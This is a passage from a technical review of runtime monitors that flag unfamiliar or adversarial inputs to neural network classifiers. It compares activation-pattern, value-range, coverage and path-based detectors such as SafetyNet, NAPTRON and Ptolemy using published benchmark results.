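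An input that produces an unseen pattern may still be classified correctly. At γ = 0 on MNIST, the classifier was right on 684 of the 766 flagged images. For a related monitor that stores ranges of values, *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes when a warning would prove an error. The stored set must be so complete that no further example of a known class would enlarge it. An input outside the set then can't belong to the predicted class. A finite collection of images can't establish that this condition holds.

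A pattern seen in training is even weaker evidence that the network's answer is right. In *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments*, Sahu, Vállez and colleagues (2020) used the monitor with a network that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage. They monitored 512 neurons in the layer before the output and accepted only exact matches. The network misclassified 784 of 3,483 images. The monitor flagged 27 images, nine of which were misclassified, so it missed 775 of the 784 errors.

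For 720 of the missed errors, the matching training patterns came only from the class that the network had wrongly predicted. The network computes its answer from the monitored layer, so when it mistakes a diseased eye for a healthy one, that layer is likely to have the pattern of a healthy eye. The developers also used the patterns to find similar training images, which they showed to doctors as support for the network's answer. In those 720 cases, the images would have supported the wrong diagnosis.

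### Allowing for small input changes

The guarantee also doesn't prevent alarms about trivial differences. On a laboratory race track, slight changes in lighting could produce a new pattern. To prevent this, *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) builds the monitor from ranges around the training images. The algorithm lets each input value change by up to Δ and calculates a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every monitored neuron's value. If l is above the neuron's threshold, the bit is 1. If u is at or below the threshold, the bit is 0. Otherwise the bit becomes a "don't care", and the monitor accepts both values.

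In the earlier three-neuron layer, the input (1.05, 1) has the code 111. With Δ = 0.1, the first two sums stay positive, but the third can lie between −0.15 and 0.25. The monitor therefore stores 11–, which stands for 111 and 110, and accepts the nearby input (0.95, 1). Widening by γ = 1 would also accept 011 and 101, which no change of this size can produce. Don't-care bits do not enlarge the BDD, because it can skip them.

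Cheng proves that if the monitor warns about an input, that input differs from every training image by more than Δ in at least one value. The monitor therefore never warns about an image that stays within Δ of a training image, even if an attacker chose the changes and the network's answer is now wrong. The calculated bounds may also be wider than the range of values that can occur, in which case the monitor accepts more patterns than necessary. Designers can apply Δ to the values of a hidden layer instead of the input.

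On the race track, the network computed a driving path from camera images. The best ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of normal images, and the robust version on 0.125%. At ten images per second, this would reduce false alarms from about one every 16 seconds to one every 80 seconds. Cheng reports that the detection rate for darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed roughly the same, but gives no figures. Cheng also does not specify whether these monitors stored on-off patterns or value ranges. Some other monitors raised no false alarms but rarely gave warnings either.

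The same paper suggests using two bits per neuron to record which of four intervals its value falls into. This recovers some of the lost magnitude, but it doubles the number of BDD variables and makes the Hamming distance hard to interpret. If the intervals from lowest to highest are 00, 01, 10 and 11, the neighbouring intervals 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 01 and 11, which are further apart, differ in only one.

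### Storing ranges of values

A simpler monitor that keeps magnitudes stores each neuron's smallest and largest values on the training data, usually with a small margin, and warns when a new value falls outside that range. Together these ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. If the three-neuron layer's reference inputs all had coordinates between 2 and 4, the monitor would flag the input (30, 30), which a binary code cannot distinguish from (3, 3).

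However, a single box does not record which combinations of high and low values occurred in training, as a set of binary patterns does. Suppose two neurons have values near (0, 1) for some training images of a class and near (1, 0) for others. With a threshold of 0.5, the binary monitor stores 01 and 10, and flags the unseen pattern 11. The box runs from 0 to 1 in both directions, so it accepts (1, 1). Henzinger and colleagues address this by clustering the training images of each class and giving each cluster its own box. Their monitor accepts an image if its neuron values fall into any box of the predicted class.

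They compared the time and memory that both kinds of monitor need. On a layer of 84 neurons, the BDD exceeded the computer's 8 GB of memory while it was being built, so the practical limit can be well below 200 neurons. On MNIST, they report building times of 8 seconds for the boxes and 48 seconds for the BDD, but the 8 seconds exclude about 159 seconds of clustering, so the boxes took longer to build overall. The boxes were faster to use, taking about 2 seconds to check 10,000 images across four layers, while the BDD took 17 seconds for one layer.

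Range monitors can be poor at predicting errors. Hashemi and colleagues tested monitors that store an interval containing about 95% of each neuron's normal values and raise an alarm when too many neurons fall outside their intervals. They set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 10% of correctly classified images. With one set of intervals per class, it caught only 5.2% of misclassified CIFAR-10 images, worse than flagging 10% of images at random. With three clusters per class, it caught 21.7%. On traffic signs, clustering raised the share of errors caught from 21.7% to 49.9%. A method related to the Mahalanobis distance caught 24.2% on CIFAR-10 without any clusters.

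The clustered monitor still caught 19.6% of the CIFAR-10 errors when it used only the most relevant quarter of the neurons. This result supports the 2018 decision to monitor a subset, although the test used value ranges instead of bits.

A box gives only a yes-or-no verdict, which makes it hard to compare with other detectors. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for comparing 19 monitors, but leaves the box monitor out of its AUROC table because that monitor has no single threshold to vary. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) adds an "uncertain" verdict, but a full ranking of inputs requires a graded score.

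*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* provides one by counting how many values lie outside their ranges. For an input x with predicted class k, the score is

S(x) = min_c Σᵢ 1[φᵢ(x) is outside the range (L_ci, U_ci)],

where c runs through the clusters of class k, φᵢ(x) is the i-th monitored value, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A variant adds up how far the values lie outside. In image networks, the monitored values for each channel are its lowest and highest value and its firing fraction, the share of positions at which it fires. The method also uses firing fractions to form the clusters.

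The researchers also built boxes from each kind of value separately, using the same network, training images and clusters. This allows a fairly direct comparison of on-off and continuous information, because the firing fraction depends only on which neurons fire, while the lowest and highest values depend on how strongly they respond. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Values in the boxes (AUROC) | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
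|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing fraction | 0.958 | 0.902 | 0.872 | 0.721 |
| Lowest value | 0.943 | 0.905 | 0.864 | 0.779 |
| Highest value | 0.933 | 0.897 | 0.875 | 0.758 |
| All three and the last hidden layer | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.880 | 0.775 |

On far images for CIFAR-10, the firing fractions alone did better than both the full combination and a continuous nearest-neighbour detector, which scored 0.930. On near images for CIFAR-100, they did worst, while the nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.802, possibly because images that resemble the training classes activate each channel over a similar share of the picture and differ mainly in the strength of the response. But similarity to the training classes is not enough to make the strengths necessary, since all the versions scored within about 0.01 of one another on near images for CIFAR-10.

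## Nearest-pattern search for unfamiliar images

The monitor that stores patterns in a decision diagram outputs only yes or no and becomes impractical at around 200 neurons. *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (Olber, Radlak and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that avoids both limits. It reduces a convolutional layer's pattern to one bit per channel and scores each image by the distance from its pattern to the most similar training pattern.

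### One bit per channel

A single convolutional layer may have 512 channels of 28 × 28 neurons, or about 400,000 neurons in total. The method first pools each channel, which means replacing all its values with one number, either the largest or the average. It then finds the p-th percentile of the pooled numbers and gives a 1 to every channel above it. If four channels have pooled values of 0.2, 5, 1 and 3 and p is 50, the threshold is 2 and the code is 0101. (The paper's formula instead seems to take the percentile over a dataset, separately for each channel, but its text and the group's later work describe a ranking within one image.)

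These bits mark the stronger channels rather than every channel that fires. All four channels in the example contain a positive value, so all four fire somewhere in the picture. The code would change if the third channel's value rose above the fourth's, even if no neuron switched on or off. Two images can also share a code but lie in different linear regions, because pooling discards where each channel fires. The code therefore no longer identifies a linear region, and the theory of activation regions that Olber and colleagues cite as motivation does not apply to it.

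Ranking keeps some information about relative strength but none about overall strength, since doubling every value leaves the code unchanged. It also gives every image the same number of ones, apart from ties. With 512 channels and p = 90, each code has about 51 ones, so two images that share 40 of them differ in 2 × (51 − 40) = 22 bits.

### From distances to a verdict

For a new image with code v in layer l, the score is the smallest Hamming distance to any code u in the set U_l of training codes:

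d_l(v) = min d(v, u), with u in U_l.

The detector compares v with every stored code, which a graphics card can do quickly. A set of 50,000 codes with 512 bits each takes up only 3.2 megabytes.

Each layer has its own threshold τ_l. To combine several layers, Olber and colleagues either sum the scaled differences d_l − τ_l or take a majority vote among an odd number of layers on whether the image is OOD. The vote produces no graded score, so it has no AUROC.

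The designer must choose the type of pooling, the threshold and p for each layer, and then decide which layers to use. Olber and colleagues make these choices by trying many combinations on a validation set that contains OOD images.

### Does the missing gradient make bits sufficient?

Olber and colleagues argue that bits may be enough because an inactive neuron receives no gradient. The gradient is the rate at which the network's error E changes with a weight, and training adjusts each weight in proportion to it. For the weight w_nm from neuron m to neuron n in the next layer, the derivation in Olber, Radlak and colleagues, *Supplementary material for Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, amounts to

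∂E/∂w_nm = (∂E/∂a_n) · R′(z_n) · o_m.

Here z_n is neuron n's sum, a_n is its output, and o_m is the output of neuron m. R′ is the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. A training image that leaves neuron n off therefore does not change that neuron's incoming weights.

This is correct, but the strengths still matter. When neuron n is on, the gradient contains o_m, so learning depends on how strongly the previous layer responds. The argument is a much better fit for the bias-only training that Chaudhari and Moura studied, because there an input affects training only through its code.

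The argument also concerns different bits from the ones the detector uses. At p = 90, many of the zeros belong to channels that did fire and do receive a gradient. A direct test would run the same nearest-neighbour search on the pooled values before thresholding, with the same layers and tuning. Olber and colleagues report no such comparison.

### A benchmark with three datasets

A detector tuned and tested on the same kind of OOD image may fail on another kind. Olber and colleagues therefore used three datasets. They trained the classifier on the first, tuned the detector with OOD images from the second, and tested it with different OOD images from the third. For example, they might tune a detector for a clothing classifier on handwritten digits and test it on colour photographs. They ran 308 such combinations using VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks.

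The table gives the average AUROC on VGG-16 for each training dataset. ODIN is a continuous detector that uses the classifier's confidence after rescaling the class scores and slightly altering the image. STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet are collections of photographs.

| Training images (AUROC) | Nearest pattern | Mahalanobis | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.914 | 0.884 | 0.865 |
| MNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
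| FashionMNIST | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.888 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.836 | 0.887 | 0.915 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.772 | 0.682 | 0.784 |
| STL-10 | 0.952 | 0.910 | 0.891 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.929 | 0.843 | 0.749 |

The nearest-pattern method had the best average but beat both rivals only on STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet. On ResNet-50, its best version averaged 0.857, compared with 0.856 for ODIN, and it again did clearly worse on CIFAR-10, with 0.836 against 0.923.

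Even these averages make the method look somewhat better than it is. Olber and colleagues tried 16 configurations of it on this benchmark and used the best ones in the final comparison, but ran the rival methods with the settings from the original papers' code. Only two of the 16 configurations were more accurate than the Mahalanobis detector on VGG-16, and seven were on ResNet-50. The lead of 0.001 over ODIN is best treated as a tie.

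The speed advantage over the Mahalanobis detector is clearer. The nearest-pattern method took 8 milliseconds per image on VGG-16 and 15 on ResNet-50, compared with 217 and 86 for Mahalanobis. The energy score was faster still, at 3 and 8 milliseconds.

### The cost of tuning on OOD images

A setting that works well for one kind of unfamiliar image can work poorly for another. In their supplementary material, Olber and colleagues examined the fifth layer of a VGG-16 network trained on images of clothing. With p = 30, the detector distinguished clothing from digits with 83% accuracy and clothing from random noise with 67%. With p = 90, accuracy fell to 64% for digits and rose to 79% for noise. A developer who tuned the detector only on noise would choose p = 90 and lose 19 percentage points of accuracy on digits.

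The three-dataset protocol includes such failures in its averages, so the results above reflect some mismatch between tuning and use. Olber and colleagues also found that configurations with high validation accuracy on this network tended to do well on the test images. But a developer rarely knows what unfamiliar inputs will look like, and the benchmark's datasets may not resemble them. The decision-diagram monitor avoids this problem because its designers set its tolerance using only ordinary images.

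### Unknown objects in a scene

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels it, whereas a classifier gives one answer per picture. *Detecting Out-of-distribution Objects Using Neuron Activation Patterns* (Olber, Radlak and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to object detectors under the name NAPTRON. It takes a separate pattern for every box from the part of the network that classifies the objects. In Faster R-CNN, this part processes each candidate box separately, so every box has its own neuron values. In RetinaNet and FCOS, this part uses convolutional layers, and NAPTRON takes the values of all the channels at the position of the box's centre.

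NAPTRON stores a training pattern only if the predicted box overlaps a real object enough and has the right label. It keeps a separate collection for each class and scores a new box by the distance from its pattern to the nearest stored pattern of the predicted class.

These layers need no pooling, and the percentile threshold lowered the AUROC. In the second layer of Faster R-CNN's classification part, the AUROC was 0.771 with plain ReLU bits, 0.767 when the weakest 45% of values counted as off, and 0.750 when the weakest 90% did. NAPTRON therefore skips the threshold and records which units actually fire.

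The researchers tested each of the three designs in two settings. In one, they trained the detector on 20 kinds of object and tested it on photographs with 80 kinds. In the other, they trained it on four of the ten kinds of object in a set of driving scenes. NAPTRON had the lowest FPR95 in all six cases and the highest AUROC in three. On Faster R-CNN, a method called VOS, which trains the network with artificial outliers, had a higher AUROC than NAPTRON in both settings (0.822 against 0.779 in the first). NAPTRON has the practical advantage of leaving the object detector unchanged.

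Its absolute performance was still poor, with an FPR95 between 57% and 87%. Olber and colleagues do not say which of the two definitions of FPR95 they use, but under either one, a threshold that correctly classifies 95% of one group misclassifies more than half of the other.

### Neuron activation coverage

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, object that an on-off threshold discards useful detail about how a neuron's values are distributed. Their detector uses graded values and asks how often training images put each neuron in a similar state. The state of neuron i combines its output z_i with its influence on the classifier's answer:

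s_i = σ(z_i · ∂D/∂z_i), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−αt)).

D measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from being equal for all classes. A neuron's state is near the middle value of 0.5 if the neuron has little influence or the classifier is undecided. The constant α sets how steeply σ rises.

The coverage of a state is

Φ_i(s_i) = min(κ_i(s_i), r) / r,

where κ_i is the density of neuron i's states in the training data and r is the density that counts as full coverage. The score for a layer is the average of Φ_i over its neurons, and a low total over the layers indicates an OOD image. In practice, the method divides the possible states into intervals and counts training images. If full coverage requires 50 images in an interval and only 20 fell into it, the coverage is 0.4. Three neurons with coverages of 1, 0.4 and 0 would give an average of 0.47.

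Liu and colleagues compared coverage with 21 other methods on far OOD images. Its AUROC was 0.946 on CIFAR-10 and 0.870 on CIFAR-100, while the best other method scored 0.935 and 0.829. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, ASH, which prunes activations, did slightly better than coverage, at 0.957 against 0.953. With ViT-B/16, ASH scored 0.516, little better than guessing, while coverage scored 0.932. Coverage did worse on photographs of places, scoring 0.731 with the CIFAR-100 classifier when several other methods scored about 0.80.

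These results do not show what graded values add to a binary pattern, because the 21 methods compared did not include the nearest-pattern method. The gradient also accounts for much of the improvement. In one ImageNet test, a threshold set to accept 95% of normal images also accepted 36% of OOD images when only the neurons' outputs were used, and 17% when the outputs were combined with the gradient.

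As α grows, σ approaches a step function and the states approach zeros and ones. With one layer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.932 at α = 100 but 0.547 at α = 1,000. This is probably because the method judges each neuron separately, so neither state looks unusual if both are common in the training data. A nearest-pattern search can still detect an unusual combination of bits, so this result does not count against it. The states do not need fine gradation, since the AUROC was 0.918 with ten intervals, 0.932 with 50 and 0.897 with 1,000.

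Coverage needs far less reference data than the nearest-pattern search, and 1,000 training images were enough for the CIFAR networks. But it also needs OOD images to tune α, the number of intervals and the required count separately for each layer. The chosen values of α ranged from 0.001 to 3,000.

### No monitor wins everywhere

A detector's rank can depend heavily on the kind of unfamiliar input. Using the Monitizer tool on an MNIST classifier, Azeem and colleagues found that GradNorm, a gradient-based method, was the best monitor for digits with added noise, with an AUROC of 0.89, but its AUROC was 0 for digits with inverted colours. The nearest-pattern method is not among the tool's 19 monitors.

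An AUROC of 0 means the monitor separated the two groups perfectly but ranked them in the wrong order. Some of the low values in this comparison may come from scores with the wrong sign. The Gaussian monitor had an AUROC of 0.06 for CIFAR-10 images, yet in a separate test with a tuned threshold it flagged 99% of them and 29% of normal digits. Reversing the sign would not fix GradNorm, because its AUROC for noise would then fall to 0.11.

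The ranking of the monitors also depends on the images used to tune them. The energy monitor detected noise better than the Gaussian one when Azeem and colleagues tuned the monitors to detect Japanese characters, but worse when they tuned them on CIFAR-10 photographs.

A detector's results can also depend on the computer's hardware. One version of the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 1.00 for inverted digits on a graphics card and 0.12 on an ordinary processor. The two processors differ only in rounding errors of up to about one millionth, but calculating the covariance matrix can magnify these errors enormously. A pattern-based detector may therefore beat a Mahalanobis baseline because the baseline's calculation is unstable.

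### Image benchmarks in 2026

Many of the pairings in the 308 experiments, such as digits against photographs, are now easy to tell apart. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) presents a detector that uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the detector's AUROC was 1.00 for MNIST digits but 0.918 for CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar to those in CIFAR-10.

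Researchers now commonly use OpenOOD, a shared collection of tests that reports results for near and far images separately. Genç et al. (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, say that it divides the images by their similarity to the normal data. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) says that the ImageNet division instead follows how hard the images are to detect. OpenOOD also supplies OOD images for tuning. For ImageNet, these are 1,763 images from a collection whose remaining images serve as one of the far test sets, so the tuning and test images are less separate than in the three-dataset protocol.

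Testing has also spread beyond everyday photographs. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) includes tests on the medical benchmark OpenMIBOOD and the industrial benchmark ICONIC-444. It retunes the detectors for each benchmark because most methods' settings were chosen using everyday photographs.

The hardest recent test uses labeling mistakes in ImageNet. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray. The images are difficult because people had already mistaken them for members of one of the 1,000 classes.

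They tested 21 detectors on each of eight classifiers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the best combination of detector and classifier accepted 64.4% of the OOD images. For the classifier EVA02-L, the best detector accepted 65.0% of them, compared with 16.9% on NINCO (an earlier hand-checked set) and 1.2% on a set of plant photographs. Versions of the Mahalanobis distance that first scale the activations to length one did best on six of the eight classifiers. Neuron activation coverage did best on one, where it accepted 73.3% of the OOD images.

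Models that match images with text did better when Rozumnyi and colleagues gave them names of similar things outside ImageNet. The best result was about 51% with names generated by a language model and 6% with the correct names of the 655 images, which no real detector would have. The models' internal values therefore contain enough information to separate most of these images, but a detector must be given the right alternatives to look for. None of the 21 detectors uses binary patterns, so it is unknown how well a nearest-pattern search would work on these images.

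## Quantised codes and activation paths against adversarial images

Unfamiliar images usually look different from the training data, but an adversarial image looks almost the same as a normal one. Let C(x) be the label that a classifier gives an image x, and suppose this label is correct. An image x′ is adversarial if it is close to x but C(x′) ≠ C(x). "Close" may mean that few pixels differ, that no pixel differs by much, or that the total difference is small. Attackers usually search for x′ with the gradient, which is the rate at which the classifier's error changes with each pixel value. The gradient shows which small changes increase the error most.

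An adversarial image can have exactly the same firing pattern as the original, because the highest-scoring class can change within a linear region. Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, nevertheless hypothesised that adversarial images usually produce abnormal patterns in a network's late layers. They suggest that most regions contain no training images, so nothing in training keeps the neurons' values there small. An attacker can use large values there to change the label, but the image must cross many region boundaries to reach them, and each crossing flips a bit of the pattern.

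In their experiments, this explanation is weakest for an attack called DeepFool, which changes an image just enough to change its label. The resulting codes are closer to normal and harder to detect. Detection becomes easier when the attack continues until the classifier is confident in the wrong label.

### SafetyNet

SafetyNet adds a detector to an ordinary image classifier. The detector quantises the ReLU values in a late layer, which means replacing each value with one of a few levels. One threshold gives two levels and a binary code, while three thresholds give four levels and preserve some information about strength. A support vector machine then compares the code c with stored codes cᵢ from natural and adversarial images:

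f(c) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + b.

Here yᵢ is 1 if the stored image was natural and −1 if it was adversarial. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b. The detector classifies an image as natural if f(c) is positive and adversarial if it is negative. For binary codes, ‖c − cᵢ‖² is the Hamming distance. If 2σ² = 4, a stored code two bits away counts for 61% of its weight, and one 20 bits away counts for less than 1%. The detector is therefore a weighted version of nearest-pattern search, but it needs examples of attacks.

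Lu and colleagues give their most detailed results for a classifier that checks whether a photograph and its depth map (the distance to each point) show the same real scene. The table gives the share of fake scenes that the whole system accepted as real. The detector used for comparison is a small neural network that takes continuous activations as input.

| Attack | No detector | Continuous detector | SafetyNet |
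|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Aimed at the classifier | 32.8% | 13.4% | 9.9% |
| Made on other networks (average of three) | 27.2% | 12.6% | 4.6% |
| Aimed at the classifier and the detector | 32.8% | 26.3% | 16.3% |

SafetyNet rejected 9.4% of unaltered real scenes and the continuous detector rejected 10.2%, so SafetyNet's advantage did not come from raising more false alarms. Lu and colleagues also trained SafetyNet on one attack and tested it on others, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it was about as good as the continuous detector on the attack used in training and better on the rest. The researchers believe quantisation removes subtle details that would distract the detector. This is plausible, but the two detectors also use different kinds of classifier, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of quantisation.

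A more recent experiment partly supports their explanation. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tests a detector for vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. The detector selects 256 sparse autoencoder features that respond more to adversarial images than to clean ones, and counts how many are on, averaged over the parts of the image. A rival method compares the model's raw activations with the averages for clean and adversarial images.

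Both detectors did very well when the training and test images came from the same collection. When the collections differed, such as everyday photographs and medical images, only about 70% of the rival detector's alarms were correct. The feature count, combined over three layers, mostly kept both the share of correct alarms and the share of attacks caught above 90%. Both detectors did much worse on new attack methods when they used the layer that passes visual information to the language model, although the feature count remained reliable in an early vision layer.

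### The missing gradient

Lu and colleagues also argue that SafetyNet is hard to evade because it gives an attacker no useful gradient. A slight change to a pixel slightly changes a neuron's value, but usually not its quantised level. The detector's score then stays the same, so the attacker can't use it to work out how to change the image. A small σ makes evasion harder still because the score is almost flat far from any stored code.

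To test this, they gave the attacker full access to SafetyNet and replaced its steps with smooth curves that have a gradient. This attack was more successful than one aimed only at the classifier, but less successful than the same kind of attack on the continuous detector (last row of the table).

On CIFAR-10, DeepFool aimed at both the classifier and the detector succeeded in 22% of attempts against SafetyNet and 96% against the continuous detector. But an attack that limits the total change to the image succeeded more often against SafetyNet (18.7%) than against the continuous detector (12.3%). The 18.7% figure overstates how well SafetyNet detected this attack, because only 29.6% of the altered images changed the classifier's answer, and SafetyNet missed 63% of those.

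On CIFAR-10, an additional rule rejects an image if the second most likely class has more than a quarter of the probability of the first. This rule reduced the two success rates against SafetyNet to 8.3% and 7.3%, but it also rejected up to 7% more natural images. It uses the classifier's continuous output, so the improvement does not come from the binary code.

Lu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that finding an adversarial image with a prescribed code is intractable. Inputs that share a full firing pattern form one convex region, but those that share only a late layer's code may form several separate regions. However, finding ordinary adversarial images is also a non-convex problem that nobody can solve exactly in general, and attackers routinely find solutions that are good enough.

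Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, produced altered MNIST digits that passed their own implementation of SafetyNet 98% of the time. Quantisation had made adversarial images harder to find with a gradient-based search, but the images still existed. When a gradient-based attack fails against a detector with no useful gradient, the detector may be robust or the attack may be unsuitable. Lu and colleagues' tests could not distinguish between these explanations.

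### Effective paths

An on-off code treats every active neuron alike, though some affect the answer greatly and others almost not at all. In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) instead record only the connections that contribute most to the predicted class. They call this set of connections an effective path, although it usually contains several neurons in each layer.

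The extraction begins at the output neuron for the predicted class, p, and works backwards. If neuron k in the previous layer has output n_k and is connected to p by the weight w_kp, its contribution is n_k · w_kp. The method chooses the smallest set K of connections for which

Σ n_k · w_kp ≥ θ · n_p, summed over k in K,

where n_p is the value of the output neuron and θ is the chosen share. In practice, it sorts the contributions and adds them up from the largest until they reach the threshold. It then does the same for every neuron it has just selected, until it reaches the first layer.

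For example, four neurons might connect to the predicted class with weights 3, 3, 0.25 and 5. The table uses θ = 0.8 and shows two training images of that class and a new image that the network assigns to it.

| Image | Outputs | Contributions | Firing pattern | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training A | 2, 1, 4, 0 | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 1110 | 1100 |
| Training B | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 3, 0, 0.5, 5 | 1011 | 1001 |
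| New | 0.5, 1, 20, 0 | 1.5, 3, 5, 0 | 1110 | 0110 |

For training image A, the contributions add up to 10, so the path must account for at least 8. The first two neurons contribute 9, which is enough. The third neuron has the largest output, but its weight is so small that it contributes only 1.

The class path contains every bit that is on in at least one training image's path, so combining 1100 and 1001 by bitwise OR gives 1101. The new image's path, 0110, has two active bits, and one of them is in the class path, so the overlap is 1/2. An on-off detector would not flag the new image because it has the same firing pattern as training image A. Selecting neurons by contribution shows that the new image's prediction depends heavily on a neuron that hardly mattered for the training images.

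The OR operation also loses information. A new path 0101 would have an overlap of 1 with the class path, although neither training image activated the second and fourth neurons together. The box monitors, which store a range for each neuron, have the same weakness.

Qiu and colleagues measure overlap by dividing the number of shared connections by the size of the new image's path. Jaccard similarity would be close to zero even for normal images, because a class path is far larger than a single image's path. In LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, almost all normal test images had an overlap of 1, while most adversarial images had a lower overlap.

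In larger networks, the detector combines the overlaps from different layers. It also extracts a second path, starting from the second most likely class. For an adversarial image, that class is often the correct one, so the second path tends to overlap more with its class path than for a normal image. The final score is a weighted sum of the first path's overlaps minus a weighted sum of the second path's overlaps.

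The AUROC was 0.92 to 0.95 on LeNet, 0.85 to 0.86 on AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, and 0.88 to 0.89 on ResNet-50. One attack that repeatedly adjusts all the pixels lowered the AUROC to 0.82. Qiu and colleagues fit the weights in the score to adversarial examples, although they say the method needs no knowledge of specific attacks. About 100 training images were enough on AlexNet, and the detector also worked on attacks left out of the fitting. The researchers did not test the detector against attackers who know about it.

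Extracting a full path took 1.4 seconds per image on AlexNet and 68 seconds on ResNet-50. Using only the last few layers reduced the time to less than a second on both networks with little loss of accuracy. This is still much slower than Olber and colleagues' nearest-pattern search, which took 15 milliseconds on ResNet-50.

### Ptolemy

In *Ptolemy*, Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020) designed a chip that extracts paths while the network runs. Their paths consist of neurons instead of connections. A small classifier of 100 decision trees uses the overlap between a new image's path and the path of its predicted class to decide whether the image is adversarial.

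On AlexNet, the average AUROC over five attacks was 0.94 with θ = 0.5. It was 0.86 with θ = 0.1, which leaves out too many important neurons, and 0.91 with θ = 0.9, which makes the paths of different classes too similar. Sorting the contributions is slow, so Gan and colleagues also tried fixed thresholds. The table shows the simulated time to classify and check an image, relative to classification alone.

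| What the path contains | AlexNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The fewest neurons that contribute the share θ | 12.3 | 195.4 |
| Neurons whose contribution exceeds a fixed value | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Neurons whose own output is large | 1.02 | 2.1 |

The first two versions trace the network's output backwards, so they can't start until the network has produced it. The third selects neurons in one layer while the network computes the next, which explains its overhead of only 2% on AlexNet. When the first version used only the last three layers of AlexNet, its relative time fell from 12.3 to 1.1 and its accuracy hardly changed.

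The third version ignores contributions and is close to an ordinary firing pattern with a raised threshold, so comparing it with the others shows roughly how much contributions help. On AlexNet, its AUROC was 0.03 below that of the original effective paths, while the best contribution-based version was up to 0.02 above the original. On ResNet-18, all the versions were within about 0.02 of one another. Selecting by contribution therefore raised AUROC by at most about 0.05 in these tests, a modest gain for the extra computation.

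Gan and colleagues also tested Ptolemy against attackers with full knowledge of the detector. These attackers made small changes to images so that the activations resembled those of a normal image from another class. All the altered images fooled the classifier. Ptolemy still detected many of them, but less reliably as the attackers imitated activations in more layers. It did worse against the strongest version of this attack than against ordinary attacks.

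This test was harder for the attacker than necessary, because many different sets of activations have the same path and an attacker needs only one of them. Gan and colleagues acknowledge this and leave more intelligent searches to future work. They point out that trying every possible image would be hopeless and that the path has no gradient, but SafetyNet's failure shows why neither point establishes that a detector is secure.

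### Paths selected for detection

Effective paths show how the network reached its answer, but they may not contain the neurons that best reveal an anomaly. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) search for those neurons directly in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*. Each of their paths contains one neuron per layer, or one channel if the layer is convolutional, so a path through a five-layer network yields five numbers.

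The search starts with a random path for each class. The method fits a tight boundary around the values that the class's training images produce along this path. It then measures how many anomalies fall outside the boundary when the threshold accepts 95% of normal images. Next it replaces one neuron at random and keeps the new path if it catches more anomalies. The path is final after 5,000 of these steps. The method repeats the whole search to get 21 paths per class, which vote on each new image.

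Zhao and colleagues compared this continuous detector with the original overlap method and with a hybrid that applies their boundaries to 21 single-neuron paths chosen at random from the effective paths. The table shows averages of their results on five networks. "Fooling images" are meaningless pictures that a classifier confidently assigns to a class.

| Anomalies (average AUROC) | Overlap of effective paths | Values on effective paths | Values on selected paths |
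|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images | 0.904 | 0.934 | 0.976 |
| OOD images | 0.881 | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| Fooling images | 0.472 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The first two columns suggest that activation values contain useful information that the overlap discards, particularly about images unlike the training data. The overlap method was no better than guessing on fooling images. Zhao and colleagues explain that extraction starts from the predicted class, so an image that the network confidently assigns to a class tends to have a normal path for that class. For DeepFool images on one ResNet, however, the overlap method did better than the hybrid, with an AUROC of 0.90 compared with 0.79.

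The strong results in the last column depend partly on the anomalies used in the search. For adversarial images, the search used examples of all five attacks in the test. When it used examples of only one attack, a simple one-step method, the share of DeepFool images caught on a CIFAR-10 ResNet fell from 85% to 31%, with 5% of normal images flagged. The normal images in the search also came from the test set, so the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new images.

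The search took between 1.6 and 8.5 hours, depending on the network and the dataset, but checking a new image is fast. Zhao and colleagues did not test the detector against attackers who know about it. *GraphRectify* (2026) points out that such attackers can often evade detectors that seem reliable against ordinary attacks.

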